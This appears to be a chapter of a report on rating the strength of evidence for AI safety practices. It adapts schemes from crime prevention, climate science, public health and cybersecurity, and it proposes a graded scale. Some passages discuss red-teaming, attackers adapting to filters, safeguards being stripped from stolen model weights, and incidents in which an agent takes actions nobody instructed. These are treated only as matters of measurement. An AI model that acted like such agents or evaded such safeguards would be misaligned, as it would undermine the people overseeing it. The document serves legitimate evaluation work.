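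Security cameras in car parks show why the mechanism matters. Cameras might reduce theft by catching thieves, by scaring them off, or by reminding drivers to take precautions. Each explanation is testable. If nobody has identified a thief on the footage, the cameras can't be working by catching them. The mechanism also affects which cameras to buy. Hidden cameras won't scare off thieves who don't know about them, so a town that installed them after reading a study of visible cameras might get no benefit.

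A review scores 0 for mechanism if it treats the measure as a black box, and 1 if it broadly states a theory of how the measure works. It scores 2 for a detailed theory drawn from research or practice, 3 for precise predictions from that theory, and 4 only for testing the theory on data assembled for the purpose. A review that properly tested a theory and refuted it would also deserve a 4, so the score doesn't mean that the theory is right.

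Few measures have been tested this way. Johnson and colleagues cite a review of "broken windows" policing, in which police tackle minor disorder hoping to prevent serious crime. One theory is that this makes residents less afraid and so more willing to act together against crime. The reviewers looked for studies of fear and collective action, found no support for the theory, and concluded there were too few studies to settle it.

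The College of Policing's *Crime reduction toolkit*, a public website for police and others in Britain, uses EMMIE and shows each measure's effect on crime next to the quality of the evidence. It has listed electronic monitoring of offenders with "very strong" evidence but "mixed findings", and prison and other custodial sentences with "strong" evidence of an overall rise in crime. A reader who saw only the evidence ratings might think both measures reduce crime.

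The toolkit is less useful for new measures. Each entry relies on a systematic review, according to the College of Policing's *About the crime reduction toolkit*, so a measure that nobody has reviewed has no entry. Readers can't tell from its absence whether the measure is promising, useless or just new.

### Climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, grades findings, not advice. Its authors have to combine very different kinds of evidence, including measurements, models, theory and expert judgement. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask them to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate the agreement as low, medium or high.

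This gives a grid of nine cells. Authors can often use a finding's place on the grid to assign it one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for doing this, although confidence generally increases with both evidence and agreement.

Suppose a panel used the grid to grade the claim that outside testers find dangerous behaviour that developers miss. If nearly every specialist believed the claim but only a couple of studies had tested it, the panel would write "limited evidence, high agreement". Readers could then see that the claim rests mostly on opinion.

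If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report just those two terms rather than "low confidence" or any other confidence level. They do the same when scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it. Authors should use "low confidence" only for matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting the finding.

The IPCC has a separate scale for probabilities, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and authors may not use it to express ignorance. We are confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. We might also say 50% about a question we know nothing about, but a reader should not treat the two numbers alike.

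Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to consider rating a cause separately from its effect. This would help with many claims about AI. A panel might be very sure that thieves who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, but much less sure that anyone will steal the weights. If the panel gave one confidence level for both claims, readers couldn't tell which one it doubted.

Under their rules, each author can write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Authors must also publish a "traceable account" describing the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. Critics can then dispute a particular step in the reasoning, which is more useful than disputing a rating such as "medium".

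*Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that critics found that the IPCC applied its uncertainty framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report, and that the differences between the framework's scales remain unclear. The framework also fits some questions better than others. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* addresses the difficulty of using it to judge whether policies work, a task much closer to what an AI safety panel would do.

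### Public health emergencies

Researchers cannot randomly assign epidemics to cities. The National Academies' *Evidence-Based Practice for Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2020) sets out a method that starts with GRADE and adds kinds of evidence that GRADE normally handles badly. A committee of the National Academies, a US advisory body, developed the method and tried it on four practices, including quarantine and opening an emergency operations centre.

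The committee first used GRADE to rate the studies that had measured a practice's effects. It then compared that rating with several other kinds of evidence:

- models of how an epidemic spreads
- interviews and other qualitative research
- case reports, and the reports that agencies write after an emergency or exercise
- mechanistic evidence, meaning causes and effects that scientists have already established elsewhere
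- parallel evidence, meaning studies of similar practices in other fields.

The committee judged whether each source was very supportive, supportive, inconclusive or unsupportive, and then decided whether to change the rating.

Mechanistic evidence can be very strong. A hospital doesn't need a trial to know that a backup generator above the expected flood level is more likely to stay dry than one in the basement. To judge this kind of evidence, the committee looked for rival explanations. A fall in infections after a quarantine might be due to the quarantine or to a change in the weather. But if infections rise among people quarantined together in one building, it is hard to think of a good explanation other than the quarantine. The committee therefore called the mechanistic evidence in the second case "very supportive".

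Parallel evidence, which comes from another setting, needs more caution. Health education that persuades people to protect themselves from heart disease may not persuade them to prepare for a flood that will probably never come. Under GRADE, a panel lowers the rating of such evidence because it is indirect. The committee thought parallel evidence could sometimes make a panel more certain, but the committee did not raise a low or moderate rating already based on direct evidence just because parallel evidence supported the finding.

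The committee required very supportive mechanistic or modelling evidence, or high-confidence findings from qualitative research, to raise a rating by one level. Case reports and surveys alone could not raise a rating. A rise of two levels required a combination of supportive findings from mechanisms, models or qualitative research. Read literally, two supportive sources could raise a rating further than one very supportive source, which seems too generous. The committee said that these criteria were not meant as standards and that its ratings, like any made with GRADE, depended on judgement.

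The committee set no minimum level of certainty for a recommendation, because officials in an emergency have to do something. It expected to demand less evidence for opening an operations centre than for quarantine, which can harm the people it confines. It also suggested requiring stronger evidence for preparations made in advance, when nobody is under pressure to act.

The committee found no quantitative evidence that operations centres have any effect. It didn't recommend opening them, but it still gave officials information about when and how to do so. As with the I statement in preventive care, "insufficient evidence" here doesn't mean that agencies should stop a standard practice.

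This method took two years to develop, and the reviews need a lot of time and money. When the committee reviewed systems for sharing information, it worried that the technology was changing too fast for the findings to stay relevant.

### Cybersecurity

Australia's government rates security measures without waiting for trials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents* rates the effectiveness of 37 measures as essential, excellent, very good, good or limited. The directorate, which is Australia's cyber security agency, relies on its experience of responding to attacks and of testing government networks for weaknesses. Each measure also has ratings for likely resistance from users, upfront cost and ongoing cost. Here are four of them:

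| Measure | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Ongoing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Operating system features that make flaws harder to exploit | Excellent | Low | Low | Low |
| Teaching users to avoid phishing and weak passwords | Good | Medium | High | Medium |
| Recording network traffic for later analysis | Limited | Low | High | Medium |

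A manager can see from this table within a minute that the second measure is an easy choice, because it is cheap and unlikely to annoy anyone. Recording traffic is expensive and does little compared with the other measures.

The directorate used to number the measures too, but some readers misinterpreted the ranking. It now suggests an order for each type of threat, because the best first step against ransomware may do little about a dishonest employee. Ranking AI safety recommendations in a single list would cause the same problem, because a filter against questions about pathogens is no use against someone who steals the model.

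The ratings have no separate grade for evidence and no "unknown" option, so a reader can't tell whether "very good" reflects hundreds of incidents or an educated guess. The Australian Signals Directorate (2010) does explain its reasoning in a companion guide. For instance, it says that letting only approved programs run can stop unwanted software whether it arrives by email, from a website or on a USB stick. This helps readers understand why the measure should work, but outsiders can't check the incident data behind the rating.

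Advice based on experience also goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate last updated the companion guide in 2017, and its table of measures still includes advice to block Flash, which Adobe stopped supporting in 2020. In June 2026 the directorate began consulting on a successor to the Essential Eight, the eight measures it rates "essential" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). According to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* (2026), organisations that have invested in the old list won't have wasted their effort.

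### Which features suit AI safety

In the table below, importance means the size of the benefit, which most of the schemes call effect, impact or effectiveness.

| Scheme | Are importance and evidence separate? | Can expert judgement raise a grade? | Is "unknown" allowed? | Is the working public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation Evidence | Scored separately, then merged into a category | Yes, but only on the basis of the summarised studies | Yes | Evidence, cut-offs and panel members, but individual scores are anonymous |
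| Education Endowment Foundation | Yes | No | Yes, with no impact figure below 11 studies | Yes, the rules are public |
| EMMIE | Yes | No, the scores depend on what a review covers | Partly, through scores of 0 | Yes, the scales are public |
| IPCC | It doesn't rate importance | Yes, through agreement | Yes, by giving no confidence level | Yes, in traceable accounts |
| National Academies | Yes, but it doesn't grade the size of the benefit | Yes, with support from other kinds of evidence | Yes, as "insufficient evidence" | Yes, with reasons for each rating |
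| Australian Signals Directorate | No, there is no evidence rating | Yes, the ratings are the agency's judgement | No | Partly, with reasons but no incident data |

An AI safety panel could use Conservation Evidence's scoring method almost unchanged, since separate, anonymous scores work as well for outside audits as for toad tunnels. But far more AI safety practices would probably be rated "unknown", which would make that category less useful by itself. The panel would also need to publish the scores, so that developers could tell the promising practices in that category from the hopeless ones.

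Conservation Evidence lets experts use only the summarised studies, which would be too strict for AI safety because much of the relevant knowledge comes from older fields. Model weights, for example, are valuable files, and security engineers have spent decades protecting such files. The National Academies' method lets a panel count this knowledge without claiming that anyone has tested it on AI developers.

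Relying on mechanisms is risky because plausible ones are very easy to come up with. The generator example is convincing because everybody understands floodwater. Nobody understands large AI models nearly as well, so an explanation of why a certain kind of training makes a model honest may be wrong in ways no one has thought of. Hospital safety experts have similarly argued over how far good sense can replace trials. AI safety panels should therefore raise a recommendation's grade on the basis of a mechanism only when someone has established that mechanism independently of the recommended practice, as physicists have with falling objects and engineers have with encryption.

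EMMIE's questions about mechanism and conditions are worth asking because developers replace their models so often. A panel that knows why a safeguard worked has some basis for judging whether it will work on the next model, but one that knows only that harmful answers fell by 40% has to guess. EMMIE's reliance on systematic reviews is less suitable, because a toolkit limited to practices with such reviews would leave out most of AI safety.

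The padlock thresholds don't transfer either. Few AI safety practices have 11 comparable studies, let alone 120, and a lower threshold would favor whatever is easiest to study. There is also no equivalent of months of progress. Schools measure attainment with tests, but researchers studying a filter count blocked answers, and nobody knows how many blocked answers equal one prevented attack. A panel that invented such a unit would be presenting guesses as measurements. The foundation's refusal to publish an impact figure when evidence is thin is still a good model for any number of this kind.

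The IPCC rates evidence and agreement separately, which suits AI safety because the field has so many confident opinions. But agreement should count for less in AI safety than in climate science, because many of the specialists work for a few companies or have trained with one another, so their views are not very independent. A panel could report agreement without letting it raise the evidence grade.

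AI safety could borrow the columns for cost and user resistance from the Australian table, since developers will ask about both anyway. It can't rate effectiveness as confidently, because the directorate sees real attacks and can learn which defences failed, whereas the worst harms from AI have not happened. Developers do have this kind of experience with more common problems, such as people tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden answers, but they would have to share their records before a panel could use them.

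## Turning a recommendation into a claim that evidence can test

None of these schemes could grade the recommendation "conduct robust red-teaming", because no result could count against it. If a developer tests a model and the model later helps someone make a poison, a defender of the advice can always say the red-teaming wasn't robust enough. "Red-teaming" also covers so many practices that two panel members could both rate the recommendation "high" while thinking of quite different ones.

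### Rewriting the advice

A GRADE question specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. An AI safety panel should add an actor, because a developer, an outside tester and a regulator have different access to a model. It should also add a date, because a safeguard that works on release day may fail once people have had time to attack it. The table applies all six parts to red-teaming, with invented details.

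| Question | Answer | What the answer rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A company that develops general-purpose models | A hospital that only uses them |
| On which systems? | New models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, according to the company's own tests | A chatbot that answers questions about train times |
| Doing what? | Paying outside biologists to attack the model for four weeks before release, and fixing what they find | An afternoon of staff typing in rude prompts |
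| Compared with what? | Testing and fixing by the company's own staff | No testing at all |
| To change which outcome? | The share of dangerous biology requests that the model answers, using requests the testers haven't seen | The number of flaws the testers find |
| By when? | Six months after release | A check on release day only |

The claim is now that if a company pays outside biologists to attack such a model for four weeks before release, and fixes what they find, the model will answer a smaller share of dangerous biology requests six months after release than if only the company's staff had tested it. A study could show this is false. The panel should also decide in advance how large a drop in that share would be worth paying for, as the pneumonia panel did with deaths.

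It is easy to choose the wrong outcome to measure. For example, a high count of flaws found by testers could mean that the testers were thorough or that the model was bad. The count is still tempting to use because companies probably already keep it.

The comparison needed to test a claim is often missing. Suppose a company reports that its released model answers 3% of dangerous requests. The company's safeguards did a great deal if the model answered 60% before they were added, but almost nothing if it answered 4%. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* examines what leading developers disclose and finds that the companies rarely evaluate both versions of a model and that their published results are often too vague to inform policy. A panel may therefore write a testable claim that only the companies could test.

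A precise claim will match few existing studies, and perhaps none, but the panel shouldn't make the claim vague again for that reason. It can still use, for example, a study of chemists who attacked a different model for two weeks, as long as it treats the study as indirect evidence.

### Splitting and merging

Many recommendations combine several practices. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists severity scoring, drills, reporting channels and independent outside auditors as a single item. A panel should grade these four separately, because a company could run drills without hiring auditors, and a study of drills would not provide evidence about auditors.

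A recommendation can usefully be split when an organisation could sensibly adopt one part without the others. An alarm needs someone to answer it, so the two belong in one claim. Staff reporting is a harder case. Under one heading, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists anonymous reporting channels, guarantees against retaliation, limits on non-disparagement agreements (contracts that stop people from criticising an employer) and outside services that handle reports. A company could adopt any of these alone, but staff who expect to be fired may never use the channel. The panel should therefore grade the channel both alone and together with the guarantee. Splitting further, say by whether staff report by phone or web form, would probably produce many claims that nobody has studied.

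Merging is the reverse problem. Suppose three frameworks contain these lines:

- "Set up a confidential line for safety concerns."
- "Let employees report risks in confidence."
- "Publish a whistleblowing policy."

The panel should answer the six questions for each line, and merge two lines if a study of one would be equally good evidence for the other. The lines about reporting in confidence meet this condition, so they should be merged. A company could publish a policy without opening any channel, so the line about the policy needs its own grade.

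The panel should keep the original wording and source of every recommendation it merges, so that a framework's users can find the grade and object if the merged claim distorts the advice. If a framework doesn't name the risk that a practice addresses, the panel has to supply the outcome itself and should say so.

Language models can suggest which lines match, but people should decide. In their 2025 scan, Saeri and colleagues had models propose a category for each mitigation. A team member then accepted or changed each proposal and recorded the reason for any change. The same process would work equally well for merging lines.

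### From a reporting channel to less harm

The claim about reporting channels might be that a developer which lets staff report safety concerns in confidence to someone outside their management line, and bans retaliation, will have fewer serious incidents over the next two years than if staff could report only to their managers. Nobody is likely to test the whole claim soon, because there are few frontier developers and serious incidents are rare. The panel can instead draw the causal pathway and look for evidence on each link:

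Channel opens → staff trust it → staff report more dangers → investigators confirm the real ones → managers fix them → fewer incidents → less harm

Most outcomes along this pathway are proxies, which researchers measure in place of the harm itself. As the heart drugs showed, a proxy can improve while the real outcome gets worse.

| Link | How to study it | Is the measured outcome a proxy? |
|---|---|---|
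| From channel to trust | Survey staff anonymously before and after the channel opens | Yes, because staff can trust a channel that doesn't work |
| From trust to reports | Open the channel to randomly chosen teams first, and compare how many real dangers each group reports | Yes, because a report prevents nothing by itself |
| From reports to confirmed dangers | Ask an outsider to recheck a sample of the reports that investigators dismissed | Yes |
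| From confirmed dangers to fixes | Follow each case and record what managers changed, and when | Yes, though a closer one |
| From fixes to fewer incidents | Compare incident rates over time or between companies | Partly, because some incidents harm nobody |
| From fewer incidents to less harm | Use the recorded costs of past incidents, and expert estimates for the worst harms | No, but estimates are weaker than measurements |

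The number of reports is especially hard to interpret. A company with no reports might have no dangers, or its staff might be afraid to report them. Opening the channel to randomly chosen teams first helps because teams with and without the channel should face similar dangers.

A hypothetical example shows why the later links matter. Suppose staff at each of two companies notice ten serious dangers a year. They report four of them to their managers without the channel, and seven with it. The first company fixes half of what staff report, so the channel leads to 1.5 extra fixes a year (3.5 instead of 2). The second fixes only a tenth, so the channel leads to 0.3 extra fixes (0.7 instead of 0.4). A study that measured only reports would find the same improvement at both companies, although the channel leads to five times as many extra fixes at the first.

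This link may be weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites evidence that only a small fraction of publicly reported AI incidents lead to a visible response or corrective action. This is indirect evidence about staff channels, since the reports are public and companies may fix problems without announcing it. But a panel that can fund only one new study should probably study what managers do with reports, because another survey of staff trust would not answer that question.

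The pathway above also leaves out a second route. A manager who knows that staff can report concerns above him may be less willing to skip a safety test. The channel would then prevent harm even if nobody used it, and a count of reports would not measure that benefit. Side effects belong in the drawing too, such as safety reports getting lost among complaints about pay.

To count incidents, the panel needs a definition. The US agencies' document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Researchers who all used these definitions could compare their results.

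The definition is too narrow for this claim because it doesn't cover an agent that an outsider has hijacked or a manager who releases a model with a known flaw, and staff might report either. The number of near-misses could be a misleading outcome measure, even though near-misses should be more common than incidents. Companies often learn of near-misses from their staff, so a good reporting channel could raise the count while making the company safer.

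### Searching for the evidence

As in a systematic review, the panel should publish a protocol before anyone looks for studies. The protocol should state the claim, the search terms, the places to search and the rules for including a study. The panel may need to change a rule when unexpected material turns up, but it should date and explain the change.

For reporting channels, the protocol should cover at least these places:

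- research papers, including preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review)
- system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model and its test results
- incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository
- other industries, such as airlines, hospitals and banks, whose staff have used reporting channels for much longer

Each source of evidence suits some practices better than others. System cards may report how well a filter works, but they mostly describe models, so they are a poor source on how a company treats its staff. Other industries are probably the best source on reporting channels, though a nurse who reports a wrong dose knows what harm it could do, while an engineer who is uneasy about a model may not.

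The panel should also ask companies for unpublished results. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, states that developers assess whether their mitigations reduce risk as much as intended. If so, some of the most useful evidence is in company files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence on how well risk management works in practice as still limited, and the panel can't tell how much of that shortage is due to secrecy unless it asks.

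A large search of company documents shows what a good record looks like. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They first collected relevant documents from ten varied companies and tested which search terms found them, giving priority to finding relevant documents over excluding irrelevant ones. They then searched every company's website, fetched every annual report and used AI agents to look elsewhere. A search of the main websites alone would have missed the 82 documents that the agents supplied, out of a final 539. Finally, they emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

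A language model sorted the 13,999 search results, but a person made each final decision. In a check of 86 decisions, the model agreed with people 80% of the time, which is good enough for sorting results but not for deciding which ones to exclude.

The researchers also published their exclusion rules. They left out job adverts, marketing and model cards (descriptions of individual models) because they were studying companies. A panel grading a filter would want those model cards, so it can't simply copy another team's rules. The researchers accepted 637 records but could not use 89 of them because of broken links, duplicates or newer versions. That should leave 548 documents, nine more than the final set. This small gap may have a simple explanation, but readers can see it only because the researchers published the counts.

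*PARIS* (Cruz et al., 2026) describes PRISMA 2020, the usual standard for such records. PRISMA lists 27 items that a systematic review should report and includes a flow diagram showing how many records the reviewers found, how many they dropped at each stage, and why. It covers only reporting, so a panel could follow it perfectly and still search in the wrong places.

### What incident reports can and can't show

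*When AI Fails, What Works?* examines how people responded to AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the responses, which it found in 6,893 articles. The model then gave each of those articles up to five labels from a list of 32, for a total of 23,994 labels. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen articles by hand and tried several prompts. Varying the prompt changed each category's share of the labels by only 1 to 3%.

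The study doesn't measure whether any response worked. It has no comparison group, and the researchers didn't follow up on incidents to see whether the harm stopped. In one example, YouTube responded to disturbing videos on its children's app by removing more than 50 channels and stopping advertisements on more than 3.5 million videos, among other steps. A panel would want to know whether children then saw fewer such videos, which the data don't show.

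The list of responses even includes "avoidance and denial", for companies that reject responsibility. That category belongs in a catalogue of what companies do, but a response's inclusion is not evidence that it reduces harm. The study's 67% expansion of the earlier MIT categories is also easy to misread. It is the number of labels that fell into new subcategories (9,629) divided by the number that fell into old ones (14,365).

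News reports also rarely cover successful prevention. If an engineer reports a danger and the company fixes it, there is usually no incident and no article. A database of failures will therefore contain companies whose reporting channels failed but few whose channels succeeded. It is still useful for learning how things go wrong, which helps a panel draw the causal pathway.

### Evidence in public comments

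When US agencies plan a rule, companies, universities and campaigners send them comments that often cite research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied these citations in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. It kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments, mainly by dropping those shorter than two pages, and used a language model to extract the citations. In a hand-checked sample, the model found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out did cite something.

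In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Preprints made up 41.9% of all citations to research, so a panel that searched only peer-reviewed journals would miss much of the research that people cite to regulators.

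Many commenters also cited themselves. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 54.8% of all self-citations, and those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. A panel that invites evidence from the public should therefore record who produced each study as well as who submitted it.

Tran and colleagues suggest that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of source. That is generous, since a campaigner can find a court case, a government report and ten papers that all support the same side. Tran and colleagues also didn't examine what each citation was supposed to prove, or whether it changed any regulator's mind. A panel can use the comments mainly as leads to evidence.

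### Reporting practices in a form others can test

Searches would be easier if companies described their practices more precisely. *Unmitigated?* found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation but rarely linked it to a particular risk. Existing reporting schemes only partly fix this, according to Saeri and colleagues. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to list every control and justify including or omitting it. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 reporting scheme, replaced its open-ended questions with structured ones in May 2026 but still has no question about which mitigation addresses which risk.

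The MIT group behind the mitigation database has proposed a standard for reporting mitigations, called PRIMER. No public text of it could be found as of December 2026, so panels can't build on it yet. For now, a panel could ask companies to answer the six questions for each practice, name the risk the practice addresses, and give results from before and after they adopted it. The panel should also ask who took the measurements, because a company that reports on its own hotline has an interest in showing good results.

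## Rating the strength of evidence for an AI safety practice

Once a panel has a precise claim and a set of studies, it has to judge how strongly the studies support the claim. The AI field has no standard scale for this. In *The Gold in Bias*, a paper on checking AI systems for bias, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) note that several researchers want AI verification to rest on levels of evidence, but that no shared framework defines those levels. They compare this to the early days of evidence-based medicine.

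### A four-level scale

The scale below is an illustration adapted from GRADE. Nobody has adopted it, and a panel could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

| Level | How sure the panel is that the claim is true | Wording for a practice that seems to work |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very sure | It reduces the harm |
| Moderate | Fairly sure, though a good new study could change the panel's mind | It probably reduces the harm |
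| Low | Leaning towards yes, with serious doubts | It may reduce the harm |
| Very low | The panel doesn't know | We don't know whether it reduces the harm |

A rating of "very low" means that the evidence is weak, not that the practice is useless. If several careful experiments found that outside testing made no difference, the panel would rate the evidence for that finding "high".

As in GRADE, each kind of evidence has a starting level, which the panel then lowers or raises.

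| Kind of evidence | Starting level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised or controlled experiment | High | Apart from chance, only the practice differs between the groups |
| Before-and-after comparison | Low | Other things may have changed at the same time |
| Incident analysis | Very low | It can show how a harm happened, but rarely how often the practice would prevent it |
| Evidence from another industry | One level below the rating it earned there | The people, systems and dangers are different |
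| Formal proof | High, but only for the property proved | The proof holds only under its assumptions |
| Argument from a mechanism | Moderate if someone has established the mechanism independently, otherwise very low | Plausible mechanisms are easy to invent |
| Expert opinion | Very low | A confident expert may have no studies to point to |

If a practice has several kinds of evidence, the panel rates each kind separately and uses the highest rating, unless another kind contradicts it.

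AI researchers can test a safeguard by running two copies of a model, one with the safeguard and one without, on the same thousand requests. Doctors can't make the equivalent comparison, because they can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Randomisation is still necessary when the outcome depends on people. For example, researchers could give a filtered model to a random half of a group of novices and an unfiltered one to the rest, then compare how far they get with a harmless laboratory task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for studies of how AI affects human performance, partly to make the evidence behind safety assessments more credible.

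Some reviewers start lower. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) adapted GRADE to review 2,289 studies of AI systems that choose which model or part of a model should handle a request. It gave claims that one method outperforms another a starting rating of low, and all of those claims finished at low or very low. The studies give grounds for caution, since 38% of the appraised comparisons had a high risk of bias and only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much results varied between runs with different random seeds. But if every comparison starts at low, a careful experiment can finish only one level above a careless one. Starting at high and lowering the rating for specific faults separates them better.

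Causal reasoning about how a practice works and analogies with other industries are the hardest kinds of evidence to rate. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026), a scheme for identifying risky AI behaviour, matches types of evidence to levels used in medicine. Systematic reviews come first, followed by controlled experiments, correlations, individual cases and expert judgement. The framework gives no level to causal reasoning or analogy. An AI safety panel can't exclude them as easily, because it has little other evidence for many practices.

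The rule for evidence from other industries follows GRADE's treatment of indirect evidence and lowers the rating by one level. If a panel rates the evidence for confidential reporting lines in hospitals as moderate, the same evidence starts at low for AI developers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues accept arguments by analogy when data are scarce, but warn that an analogy gets weaker as the two systems diverge in design or context (*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). A panel could therefore lower the rating by two levels when the other industry is very different from AI development.

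A formal proof can provide strong evidence for a property other than the one that matters. Suppose engineers prove that an AI agent's software can't open a network connection. The evidence for that property is strong if the software they analysed matches the software the company runs. But the agent could still leak secrets, because an employee might paste its output into an email.

### Reasons to lower a rating

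GRADE's five reasons to lower a rating all apply to AI, but they often take forms that a medical reviewer wouldn't recognise. The reductions below are in levels.

| Problem | Usual reduction | When to leave the rating alone |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested its own safeguard | 1 | Outsiders chose the tests and checked the scores |
| Small models stood in for large ones | 1 | The effect held steady across several sizes |
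| A benchmark score stood in for harm | 1, or 2 if several links between the score and the harm are untested | Other studies connect the score to the harm |
| Attackers couldn't adapt | 2 if the attacks were fixed, 1 if attackers had little time | The claim covers only accidents |
| Unfavourable results may be missing | 1 | The researchers registered the study in advance and reported all of it |
| The results predate current models | 1 | Someone has repeated the study on a current model |

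A developer's own tests can overstate how well its filter works, even if nobody cheats. The staff who built the filter know what it handles well, so they may choose similar requests for the test, and they may stop testing once the results look good. Outside testers help only if they are skilled. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Cases* that a developer who relies on a team of testers has to show that the team is roughly as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who might misuse the system.

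Researchers often study small models because they can't afford to train large ones. A small model that has never seen text about pathogens may be unable to answer questions about them, but a larger one might work out the answers from ordinary biology. Results at several sizes help a panel judge whether a safeguard will still work in a larger model. If it cuts harmful answers by about 60% in small, medium and large models, it will probably help in a slightly larger one too. If the cuts are 60%, 40% and 20%, the panel should expect it to fail there.

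Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure something earlier on the causal pathway than harm. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this for systems that predict the results of their own actions, such as some robots. They record whether a study measured the system's predictions, its plans, its actions or its safety over time in use, because a robot can predict better and still plan badly. They separately record how directly the study tested the component, and stress that directness isn't a measure of quality. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly treats robustness, such as a robot arm's ability to work in bad light, as only indirect evidence of safety unless someone has linked it to an outcome such as fewer collisions.

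A score counts as a stand-in only if the claim is about something other than what the score measures. For example, the share of dangerous requests a model answers is a direct measure of whether a filter reduces that share, but only a stand-in for whether the filter prevents attacks.

The possibility of adaptive attackers warrants the largest reduction in the rating. A filter might block 98% of 500 known tricks, but an attacker needs only one that works and can share it with others. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing a fixed attack against a fixed defence can't support a claim of robustness against attackers who know the defence or can keep trying. They want studies to state what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had, and a panel should look for these two facts first. Drug trials rarely face this problem because diseases don't change in response to published results.

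A safeguard can also do well in a test by chance. Suppose testers attack it 300 times and never succeed. If its true failure rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.99^300), so the panel can't rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, about 10,000 of a million similar attacks would succeed. The panel should lower the rating for imprecision if a failure rate it can't rule out would make the claim false. The calculation holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, so it is too optimistic about determined attackers.

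Selective publication can easily make a useless safety practice look effective. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a useless filter, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 64%. If the company publishes only that version, outsiders will see one successful test and no failures. Mai and colleagues included preprints in their review partly because peer-reviewed work leans towards positive results, but including preprints doesn't help if the company never writes up its failures.

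They also included preprints because peer review often takes 6 to 18 months, and by then a company may have replaced the model in the study. Some practices become outdated much faster than others. A filter may depend on the details of one model, while a reporting line depends mainly on how staff and managers behave. The panel should also avoid counting the same fault twice. If a study is out of date only because the models of its time were small, its rating should drop by one level, not two.

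### Reasons to raise a rating

Replication by an outside team can raise a rating by one level. That team should have no stake in the result and should use its own tests, preferably on another company's model. GRADE has no such rule, since its reviewers judge all the studies of an outcome together. The rule makes more sense in AI safety because so much of the evidence comes from companies that test their own products. However, if the panel raises the rating for a replication, it shouldn't also use that replication to cancel the reduction for self-testing.

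A large effect can also raise the rating, but mainly in before-and-after comparisons. If break-ins fall by 90% in the month after a company changes how staff log in, it is hard to think of another change that could explain so large a drop. Under Core GRADE's cut-offs, this drop would raise the rating by two levels.

A huge effect on a benchmark shouldn't get the same treatment. A large effect helps rule out other explanations for a change, but it doesn't show that the right thing changed. A filter that refused every request would cut harmful answers by 100%, and a model that had memorised the test might do the same.

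A dose-response gradient can also raise the rating by one level. For example, it could do so if models that went through two, four and eight weeks of outside testing were progressively harder to attack, provided the companies that paid for eight weeks weren't more careful in general.

A hypothetical filter illustrates how the scale works. The claim is that the filter will at least halve the share of dangerous requests a model answers over six months, including requests from deliberate attackers. The developer switched the filter on for a random half of its accounts for two weeks, and the share fell by three-quarters.

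| Step | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The study was a randomised experiment | Start | High |
| The developer's staff chose how to score the answers | Down 1 | Moderate |
| Attackers had only two weeks to adapt | Down 1 | Low |
| An outside laboratory got a similar result on another company's model | Up 1 | Moderate |

If the claim were that the filter prevents biological attacks, the panel would lower its rating of the same studies by two more levels, to very low, because nobody has tested the links between answered requests and attacks.

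The panel should print its reasons beside each level, for example "moderate (self-scored, two-week test, repeated by outsiders)", because two practices with the same level may need different follow-up. A practice rated "low" because its only study is old needs that study repeated, while one rated "low" because its developer scored its own results needs an outside examiner. As with GRADE, a panel that finds a rating absurd should reconsider the steps that led to it, and it should publish what it changed.

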